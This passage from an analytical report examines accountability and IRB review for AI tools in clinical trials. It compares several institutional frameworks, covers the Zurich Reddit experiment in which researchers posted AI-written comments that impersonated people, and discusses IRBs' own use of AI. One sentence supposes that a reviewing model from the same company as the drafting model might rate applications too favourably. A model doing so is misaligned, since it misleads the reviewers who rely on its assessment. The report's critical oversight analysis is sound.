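There are good reasons to hold the sponsor responsible even without a mandate, since it usually chooses the model, writes the protocol and decides what investigators can see. If the model wrongly clears one participant at each of ten sites and all ten suffer similar injuries, each investigator may attribute the injury to bad luck, but the sponsor can see the pattern. However, the sponsor never examines the participants, and an investigator who expects the sponsor to take all the blame may examine them less carefully. Holding the sponsor responsible also changes little when an academic physician is both sponsor and investigator.

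The remaining option is to divide the duties according to what each party can know and control. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) supports this principle and reports that the AMA has proposed sharing responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians. In the dosing case, the vendor would be responsible for undisclosed weaknesses in the model, the sponsor for the rules on using it, and the investigator for warnings she could see and act on. This seems the fairest option because nobody is punished for an error that only someone else could have prevented.

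Its main disadvantage is that when many people share responsibility, nobody may end up being held responsible. The injured woman might have to work out which of three organisations made the decisive mistake, without access to their records. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, propose mapping the chain of accountability as part of governing a clinical AI tool, which would help only if the map named someone for each task. They have not yet validated their framework.

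Records could help settle disputes. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes software that logs the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. An inquiry could use such a log to check whether the kidney results were available when the investigator signed. The developers have tested the software only on past cases, so they do not yet know how clinicians would use these records.

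The public may expect regulators, rather than investigators, to take the lead in addressing harms from medical AI. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK about these harms. Participants saw responsibility for addressing them as shared but placed it primarily with regulators. The researchers chose a varied group, not a representative one, and asked about medical AI in general instead of trials. Still, a regulator could require every vendor to disclose its error rates, which no party to the trial can do alone.

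The fairest arrangement would probably separate compensation from blame. The sponsor would pay for the woman's care without waiting for an inquiry, and could then recover the money from the vendor or anyone else at fault. The investigator would face discipline only for what she could have known and prevented. This would cost sponsors more, but unlike participants, they can insure against injuries and include the premium in the trial's budget.

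### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A dispute over responsibility arose from research outside medicine. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had run an experiment there. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments to test how persuasive they were. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers also used a model to infer personal details, such as age and politics, from a user's earlier posts. The users had not consented and did not know they were in a study.

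The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. That made each post an AI-driven decision, and they had the information and the power to reject it. They still approved AI-written comments that falsely claimed the writer had survived rape. The main problem was that the people reading the comments had never agreed to take part, and more careful checking would not have solved it.

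The faculty's ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI-written comments. But the committee's advice was not binding, and the university said the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. It issued a formal warning to the principal investigator, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

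The researchers chose the models, wrote the instructions and approved the output, so there was no responsibility gap and it was fair to hold them responsible. It is less clear that they alone were responsible. The university had given its committee the means to foresee problems but no power to prevent them, and it had an interest in treating the matter as the researchers' failure.

The Zurich case shows that researchers can review every AI output and still violate participants' rights. One case cannot show how often human review fails to protect people, or how universities usually assign blame. It also has little bearing on the hardest version of the dosing case, because nobody had hidden the relevant facts from the Zurich researchers or forced them to post.

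## How do ethics boards review each category, and what do they miss?

The Zurich ethics committee could only advise, but a US IRB can withhold approval until the researchers change their study. An IRB could therefore require a sponsor to state who checks an AI tool's output, and when, before the tool affects anyone. No federal regulations deal specifically with AI in IRB review, according to CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review*, so whether an IRB does this depends largely on its institution's forms.

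Federal advice is also limited. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* reports that HHS has dissolved SACHRP, the committee that issued non-binding advice on AI in 2022, and that the federal office overseeing research protections has lost staff, including its director. SACHRP's successor, made up mostly of its former members, chose a subject other than AI for its first recommendations. Universities have written their own guidance, some of it based on two closely related voluntary frameworks.

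### The MRCT Center's seven questions

The MRCT Center published its framework in June 2025 with WCG, a company that reviews research. It gives IRBs seven questions to work through in order:

1. Is the activity research under the federal definition?
2. Does it involve human participants?
3. Is the AI the intervention, or does it help to administer the research?
4. What does the protocol say about the algorithm's origin and intended use?
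5. Has anyone analysed the AI's risks?
6. Does the research qualify for an exemption under the Common Rule?
7. Does it involve more than minimal risk, meaning more than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the full board must review the study. Otherwise, the study may be eligible for expedited review, which is quicker.

The MRCT Center also divides AI development into three stages. In Discovery, developers explore data and build an algorithm, and the IRB mainly checks where the data came from and whether people consented to this use. In Translation, researchers test how well the algorithm performs. In Deployment, they use a validated tool in a study where it could influence participants' care. The MRCT Center wants this stage to get the closest scrutiny, and it wants clear roles for the people who review the tool's outputs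 before those outputs influence care.

In a separate part of the framework on ethics, the MRCT Center asks whether the AI will run "autonomously or unsupervised", or whether a human decision or human oversight will come first. This should identify autonomous AI, but it does not separate decision support from AI-driven decisions, because an investigator who makes up her own mind and one who confirms an order the AI drafted would both count as human oversight. The MRCT Center also does not say what an IRB should require in either case.

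### How screening tools avoid review

The MRCT Center classes recruitment as administration and assigns it a short checklist. When an IRB following the sequence of questions reviews a screening tool in a drug trial, it therefore stops at question 3 and never asks questions 4 to 7 about that tool.

The checklist covers some of the same issues, prompting researchers to explain how they validated the tool, how they dealt with bias in recruitment and eligibility, and whether a person can review or override the AI. But a site could truthfully answer that staff can override the tool even if nobody there opens rejected charts.

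The MRCT Center offers the checklist to investigators and institutions because it believes administrative uses of AI could fall outside the IRB's purview. An IRB might therefore never see the answers. The checklist includes the question of who is "responsible and/or accountable" for concerns about the AI, but the framework contains no suggested answer. Leaving each study team to name someone is reasonable, as long as somebody checks that they have.

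The remark about purview probably concedes too much. Federal rules require an IRB to find that the selection of participants is equitable before it approves a study, a criterion the University of Washington cites in its AI guidance. A board probably could not make that finding without knowing that software does much of the selecting. The MRCT Center's own account of Deployment also lists the selection of participants among the uses of AI, so a board could justify treating a screening tool as deployed, which protects patients better.

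### Eto's three phases

The MRCT Center credits its stages to *A Novel, Streamlined Approach to the IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 white paper by Eto, Lifson and Vidal that had circulated as a preprint since 2024. Tamiko Eto, a specialist in research protections, was then at the Mayo Clinic.

Eto's (2024) slides, *A Streamlined & Compliant IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects*, separate the phases partly by their effect on people. In phase 1, researchers explore existing data. In phase 2, they validate the tool on different data, but its output must stay out of medical records and must not influence treatment, eligibility or random assignment. In one example, software classifies ultrasound images, and researchers compare its results with a radiologist's and keep everything on a research server. Phase 3 covers real settings, including any study in which a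 clinician might see the output before delivering standard care.

This rule is useful because it stops a sponsor from describing a tool that already affects participants as mere validation. Even the potassium dashboard would be in phase 3, because the investigator sees the estimate while treating the participant. But the draft order and the locked dispenser would also be in phase 3, so an IRB cannot tell from the phase which of the three arrangements it is reviewing.

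The model also has a narrow scope. *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool v2.0*, Eto's online guide for IRBs, defines AI human-subjects research as research "conducted to develop AI tools". A drug trial that uses a finished screening tool does not meet this definition, even if the tool decides who hears about the trial. A later policy brief, *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026), matches oversight to a project's maturity and its "potential human impact". To assess that impact properly, an IRB would have to consider how an error could reach a participant, and so how autonomous the tool is.

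### What universities ask

In August 2025, the University of Washington introduced its guidance for medical-school research that recruits patients from the university's health system or uses the health system's data. Researchers submit a supplementary form, and the IRB reviews one development stage at a time. Discovery and Translation studies, which must not affect anyone's care, usually qualify for expedited review. Deployment studies are more likely to go to the full board.

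Washington improves on the MRCT framework by requiring the form for administrative uses too. But its guidance does not cover an administrative tool that the health system has already approved for clinical care and business operations, if researchers use it for its approved purpose. This exception could matter for safety because Washington's examples of administration include recruitment and patient monitoring.

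Suppose the health system has approved software that warns of high potassium in ordinary patients. The heart-failure trial uses it for the same purpose, but its participants are taking a new drug that raises potassium. Nobody has tested the software on people taking that drug, so it may be less accurate for them. Researchers could still argue that the exception applies. Washington could close this loophole by requiring the approval to cover the trial's population as well as the tool's purpose.

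The University of Michigan added questions about AI to its IRB application in May 2026. The university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* requires researchers to answer yes if AI interacts with participants, analyses research data or produces outputs that inform study activities. They can answer no if they use AI only for supporting tasks such as meeting notes. Researchers who use an AI screening tool must therefore answer yes, whether or not the trial is testing the tool.

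Michigan also wants protocols to explain what part the outputs play in final decisions, how people will review them and how the team will handle errors. One item is confusing because it has the team state whether a system is "static, adaptive, or operates with limited human oversight", as if these were alternatives. The locked dispenser, for example, could be static and also operate with hardly any oversight.

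UC Irvine's *Worksheet* (2026), based on a commercial toolkit, includes some of the most relevant prompts for IRB members: who will review the data, what they will review and how often, and whether participants will receive outputs that the investigator has not seen. However, UC Irvine contrasts autonomous decision-making with pre-programmed rules, which it regards as predictable and easy to verify. A pill box that locks whenever potassium exceeds a fixed limit follows a simple rule, but it still acts before anyone has looked at the case. Members do not have to complete or keep the worksheet, so there may be no record that they considered these questions.

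A radiology researcher who reviews studies for Emory University's IRB proposes a different trigger for expert review. In his slides, *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026) recommends it when AI influences eligibility, safety, treatment or another decision about a participant, or when AI can act autonomously in a way that could affect participants or bypass meaningful human oversight. The slides do not represent Emory's official policy.

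Huang's approach is the best of these for sorting studies, because a finished tool gets the same attention as a new one if it affects people in the same way. Its one weakness is that Emory's form sends only "advanced AI" to AI-specific screening, not conventional machine learning. A conventional model that rejects patients by itself might therefore miss the expert review that Huang would otherwise recommend.

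NC State University (2025) also sorts AI by technology, distinguishing AI that analyses existing data from AI that generates new content. This distinction helps with some privacy questions, but both kinds of AI can advise a person or act alone.

The table applies each approach to a screening tool that rejects patients whose charts nobody reads.

| Approach | What decides the level of scrutiny | What happens to the screening tool |
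|---|---|---|
| MRCT Center | Intervention or administration, then stage and risk | It goes to a checklist that the IRB may not see |
| Eto | Phase of development | It falls outside the definition if the trial is not developing it |
| Washington | Stage of development, or administrative use | Researchers describe it on a form, unless the exception applies |
| Michigan | Whether AI plays a part in the research itself | Researchers declare it and explain its role in final decisions |
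| UC Irvine | Members' judgement, with an optional worksheet | Members may ask who reviews the outputs |
| Huang | Effect on participants, and autonomous action | It goes to an expert if it counts as advanced AI |

### Why a development stage is not a level of autonomy

A tool's stage of development indicates how much researchers know about its errors, and its autonomy determines whether anyone can catch them in time. A mature tool can be autonomous, and a prototype can be harmless if a person makes every decision without relying on it.

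Suppose a hospital has 3,000 patients with heart failure, 240 of whom are eligible for a trial. A well-tested screening tool finds 90% of the eligible patients and misses the other 24. Staff read only the charts the tool flags, so those 24 patients lose the chance to take part.

A second hospital has the same number of patients and a prototype that finds only 70% of the eligible ones, so it misses 72. But the protocol requires staff to read every chart, and they notice three-quarters of these mistakes. Only 18 eligible patients lose their chance, fewer than at the hospital with the better tool. (The second hospital pays for this with a great deal of staff time.)

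An IRB that considered only a tool's maturity would examine the prototype more closely. IRBs should also examine what happens to the charts that the mature tool rejects, and could ask the first hospital to read a random sample of them.

Stages are still useful because a prototype's error rate is much less certain than a mature tool's, which gives an IRB good reason to refuse to let a prototype act alone. The ratings that Wójcik and colleagues developed for trial sites would add autonomy and impact, which the stages leave out.

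### What the protocol should state

None of these institutions has separate protocol requirements for the three categories. The table lists proposed requirements, which combine the institutions' questions with the safeguards each category needs. They are for tools that affect participants' safety, such as the potassium model. The requirements for decision support also apply to the other two categories.

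| Item | Decision support | AI-driven decision | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | The investigator who makes the decision | The reviewer who confirms or rejects each output, and a deputy | The person who approved the tool's limits, and the person who can suspend it |
| When review occurs | On a schedule that includes participants the tool does not flag | Before the output takes effect, with a limit on cases per reviewer | By a deadline after each action, with regular checks of cases where the tool did nothing |
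| Override and fallback | Freedom to disregard the output, and a procedure for when the tool is down | A way to reject an output without the sponsor's permission, and a safe default if nobody responds | A way to reverse the action, switch off the tool and continue treatment manually |
| Model changes | The version in use, and who approves a new one | A new test of reviewer and tool together if a change affects the defaults | A new test of the limits before the changed version can act |
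| Error reporting | Wrong outputs that changed a decision | Wrong outputs that the reviewer caught, as well as those she missed | Every wrong action or failure to act, with a deadline for telling the IRB |

The decision-maker needs to be a named person or the holder of a specific post. "The study team will review outputs" is not enough, because each member can assume that a colleague is reviewing them.

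The protocol should also state what evidence the reviewer will have when she has to decide, because some evidence arrives too late. Eto's slides describe hypothetical software that predicts pregnancy one week after conception. US device rules exempt some diagnostic tests from the requirements for investigational devices, but only if another established test confirms the result. The software would not qualify, because no urine test can detect a pregnancy that early. Similarly, a physician who must approve a dose before the relevant blood result is available can't check the dose against that result, so her approval adds little.

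Descriptions of changes to an AI tool can easily be too vague. Huang wants researchers to distinguish changes to the model itself from changes to its instructions or to the data and software it can use. For example, a site might change a language model's instructions so that it rejects patients with missing results instead of passing them. The vendor could truthfully say that the model is locked, although the tool now excludes different people. Michigan requires IRB approval before any change in how a study uses AI. The MRCT Center suggests agreeing in advance what drop in performance would trigger a new review or a return to an earlier version. Both measures are worth having because performance can also drift when nobody has changed anything.

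When a screening tool wrongly rejects eligible patients, it causes no injury that staff could report, so error reports should not depend on injuries. The protocol could instead require the site to review a sample of rejected charts, tell the IRB how many eligible patients it found, and suspend the tool if that number reaches a limit set in the protocol.

### What participants should be told

CenterWatch advises that consent should cover AI that makes treatment decisions. The University of Washington also wants the form to explain, where relevant, whether a human will review AI outputs before they influence decisions. This is probably the most useful sentence about AI on the form for a participant, because it tells her whether anyone could stop a mistake before it affects her. The table gives possible wording for the heart-failure trial.

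| Category | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Decision support | "A computer program estimates your risk of high potassium. Your study doctor looks at the estimate and your blood results, and decides what to do." |
| AI-driven decision | "A computer program may suggest stopping your tablets. A study doctor will check your blood results before any change is made." |
| Autonomous AI | "A computer program can lock your pill box before a doctor has looked at your results. It will sometimes do this by mistake. A doctor will check within four hours, and you can call this number at any time." |

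Researchers should promise no more in the consent form than the protocol guarantees. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research*, a 2025 guide to consent wording, includes a sample statement that researchers and clinicians "are trained to review all AI outputs carefully" and must question or override any that appear wrong. Rutgers puts the statement in brackets and tells researchers to adapt it, but a busy team could easily leave it unchanged. In a trial of the locked dispenser, it would be false. A separate sample statement for autonomous tools would make that mistake less likely.

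Rutgers also suggests telling participants, where it applies, that they can ask for an alternative without AI. The heart-failure trial could offer one for the dashboard, since the investigator can work without its estimate. If the trial were testing the dispenser, a participant who refused it might have to leave the trial or join the comparison group, and the form should say so.

Researchers don't need to tell participants about every use of AI. Michigan wants the level of detail to match the significance of the AI's role. The MRCT Center asks whether researchers may sometimes say nothing, for example when the AI is a fixed part of a device and the study does not modify it. The locked dispenser could fit that description, but most participants would want to know that software could withhold their medicine. Disclosure should depend more on whether the tool can act on participants than on whether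 its algorithm is fixed.

Consent forms also have to be accurate about withdrawal. Huang advises researchers to distinguish deleting a participant's notes from retraining a model already trained on them, and not to promise retraining unless it is feasible.

People whom a screening tool rejects never see the consent form, so consent cannot protect them. The IRB's review of the screening plan may be their only protection, which is another reason to treat recruitment as part of the IRB's responsibility.

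### Do the frameworks improve review?

There is very little evidence that any of these frameworks leads to better decisions. Eto reports that her online tool has been "validated at 23+ institutions" and improved reviewers' confidence by 21%. She does not say how many reviewers took part, how she measured their confidence or whether there was a comparison group. The 21% could mean a rise from 50% to 71% of reviewers feeling confident, or from 3.0 to about 3.6 on a five-point scale.

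Even a well-measured rise in confidence would not show that reviewers had got better at finding problems. A board could feel more confident with a checklist and still overlook unread rejections, especially if the checklist did not mention them. Eto also has a professional interest in the field. CITI Program, a research-ethics training provider, describes her as a consultant on AI in research oversight whose work led to AI platforms for preparing and reviewing IRB submissions.

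Widespread adoption is weak evidence too, because the frameworks are not independent. Eto and Lifson, who wrote the white paper with Vidal, both served on the MRCT Center's task force. Washington based its approach largely on the white paper and the MRCT framework. Rutgers credits Eto for some of its sample wording and lists her consent guide and a decision tree among its references (Rutgers, 2025). If the shared approach overlooks finished tools that act alone, several institutions could overlook them too.

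A fair test of a review framework would not be very expensive. Researchers could write a dozen protocols, some with a hidden problem such as a dose change that takes effect before anyone reviews it. They could randomly assign boards to review the protocols with or without the framework, then count the problems each board found and the unnecessary demands it made. Researchers could also see which of the framework's questions helped, so that boards could drop the rest.

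### When the IRB itself uses AI

IRBs have begun to use AI in their own work, and the three categories apply there too. Software that summarises a protocol for a board member is decision support. If software proposes a level of review that a named administrator must confirm, the decision is AI-driven. Software that declared studies exempt without anyone checking would be autonomous. Its mistakes, like those of a screening tool, could go unnoticed because the board might never see a wrongly exempted study. CITI Program's podcast discusses using AI to triage protocols and has a segment on a "trap" in exempt determinations.

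Using AI to prepare or review IRB applications is attractive partly because it could save money. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites IRB budgets of about $295,000 to $2.5 million a year. Researchers and committee members also want to spend less time writing and reading applications.

The existing AI tools for helping researchers prepare submissions seem poor. Hosseini and colleagues describe a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues of 42 such applications. Only four had any training specific to IRBs, and one of those was trained on a single consent form. Only five could describe an IRB's role, the research it reviews and the standard requirements for consent.

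In another study, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ten IRB cases to three chatbots. The chatbots pointed out conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent. The researchers did not evaluate the quality of the advice. Newer models may well do better, so these results are a reason to test current tools rather than assume they fail in the same way.

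Mann and colleagues propose building language models specifically for IRBs, using local policies and records of past decisions. Such a model could check submissions for missing documents, draft preliminary reviews and compare a proposed decision with earlier ones. An interview about the idea, *Chat-IRB*, raises the concern that past decisions may be inconsistent, biased or too cautious. A model trained on the decisions of a board that had always ignored recruitment software would probably ignore it too.

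Hosseini and colleagues argue that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough. They point to AI-assisted papers that journals retracted even though authors, editors and peer reviewers had all been involved. People may lack the training or incentive to check AI's work properly, and they can lose skills they no longer practise. Hosseini and colleagues therefore want humans to be in charge, so that someone is accountable. They say AI should never vote, count towards a quorum or make the final decision.

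Hosseini and colleagues also think that mistakes in ethics review are harder to correct than mistakes in publishing. Other scientists can criticise a published paper, but they rarely see an IRB application. If an AI-written summary played down a drug's risks, the error might be discovered only after a participant had been hurt. Human reviewers make such mistakes too. The paper cites the death of Ellen Roche in a Johns Hopkins trial, which federal investigators attributed partly to an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug.

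Disclosure does not fully solve the problem either. An application is supposed to show that the researchers have thought through the risks, and they may not have done so if software wrote the section on risks. If the researchers and the IRB both use models from the same company, the reviewing model may also rate the application too favourably.

The argument is persuasive about who should be accountable, but less so about how to get good decisions. If people often miss an AI's mistakes, they can also miss them when they vote. Board members who read only the software's summary would meet the rule on voting without properly reviewing the study. They would need to read the protocol themselves, at least the parts on risk, consent and how the study uses AI.

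Hosseini and colleagues suggest a safer arrangement, in which the members finish their review before the AI looks for anything they overlooked. This gives up most of the time savings, but it prevents the software from influencing the members' first judgement and might help with the existing inconsistency between boards. An IRB could try it on studies it has already approved and count how many of the software's new concerns the members consider real.
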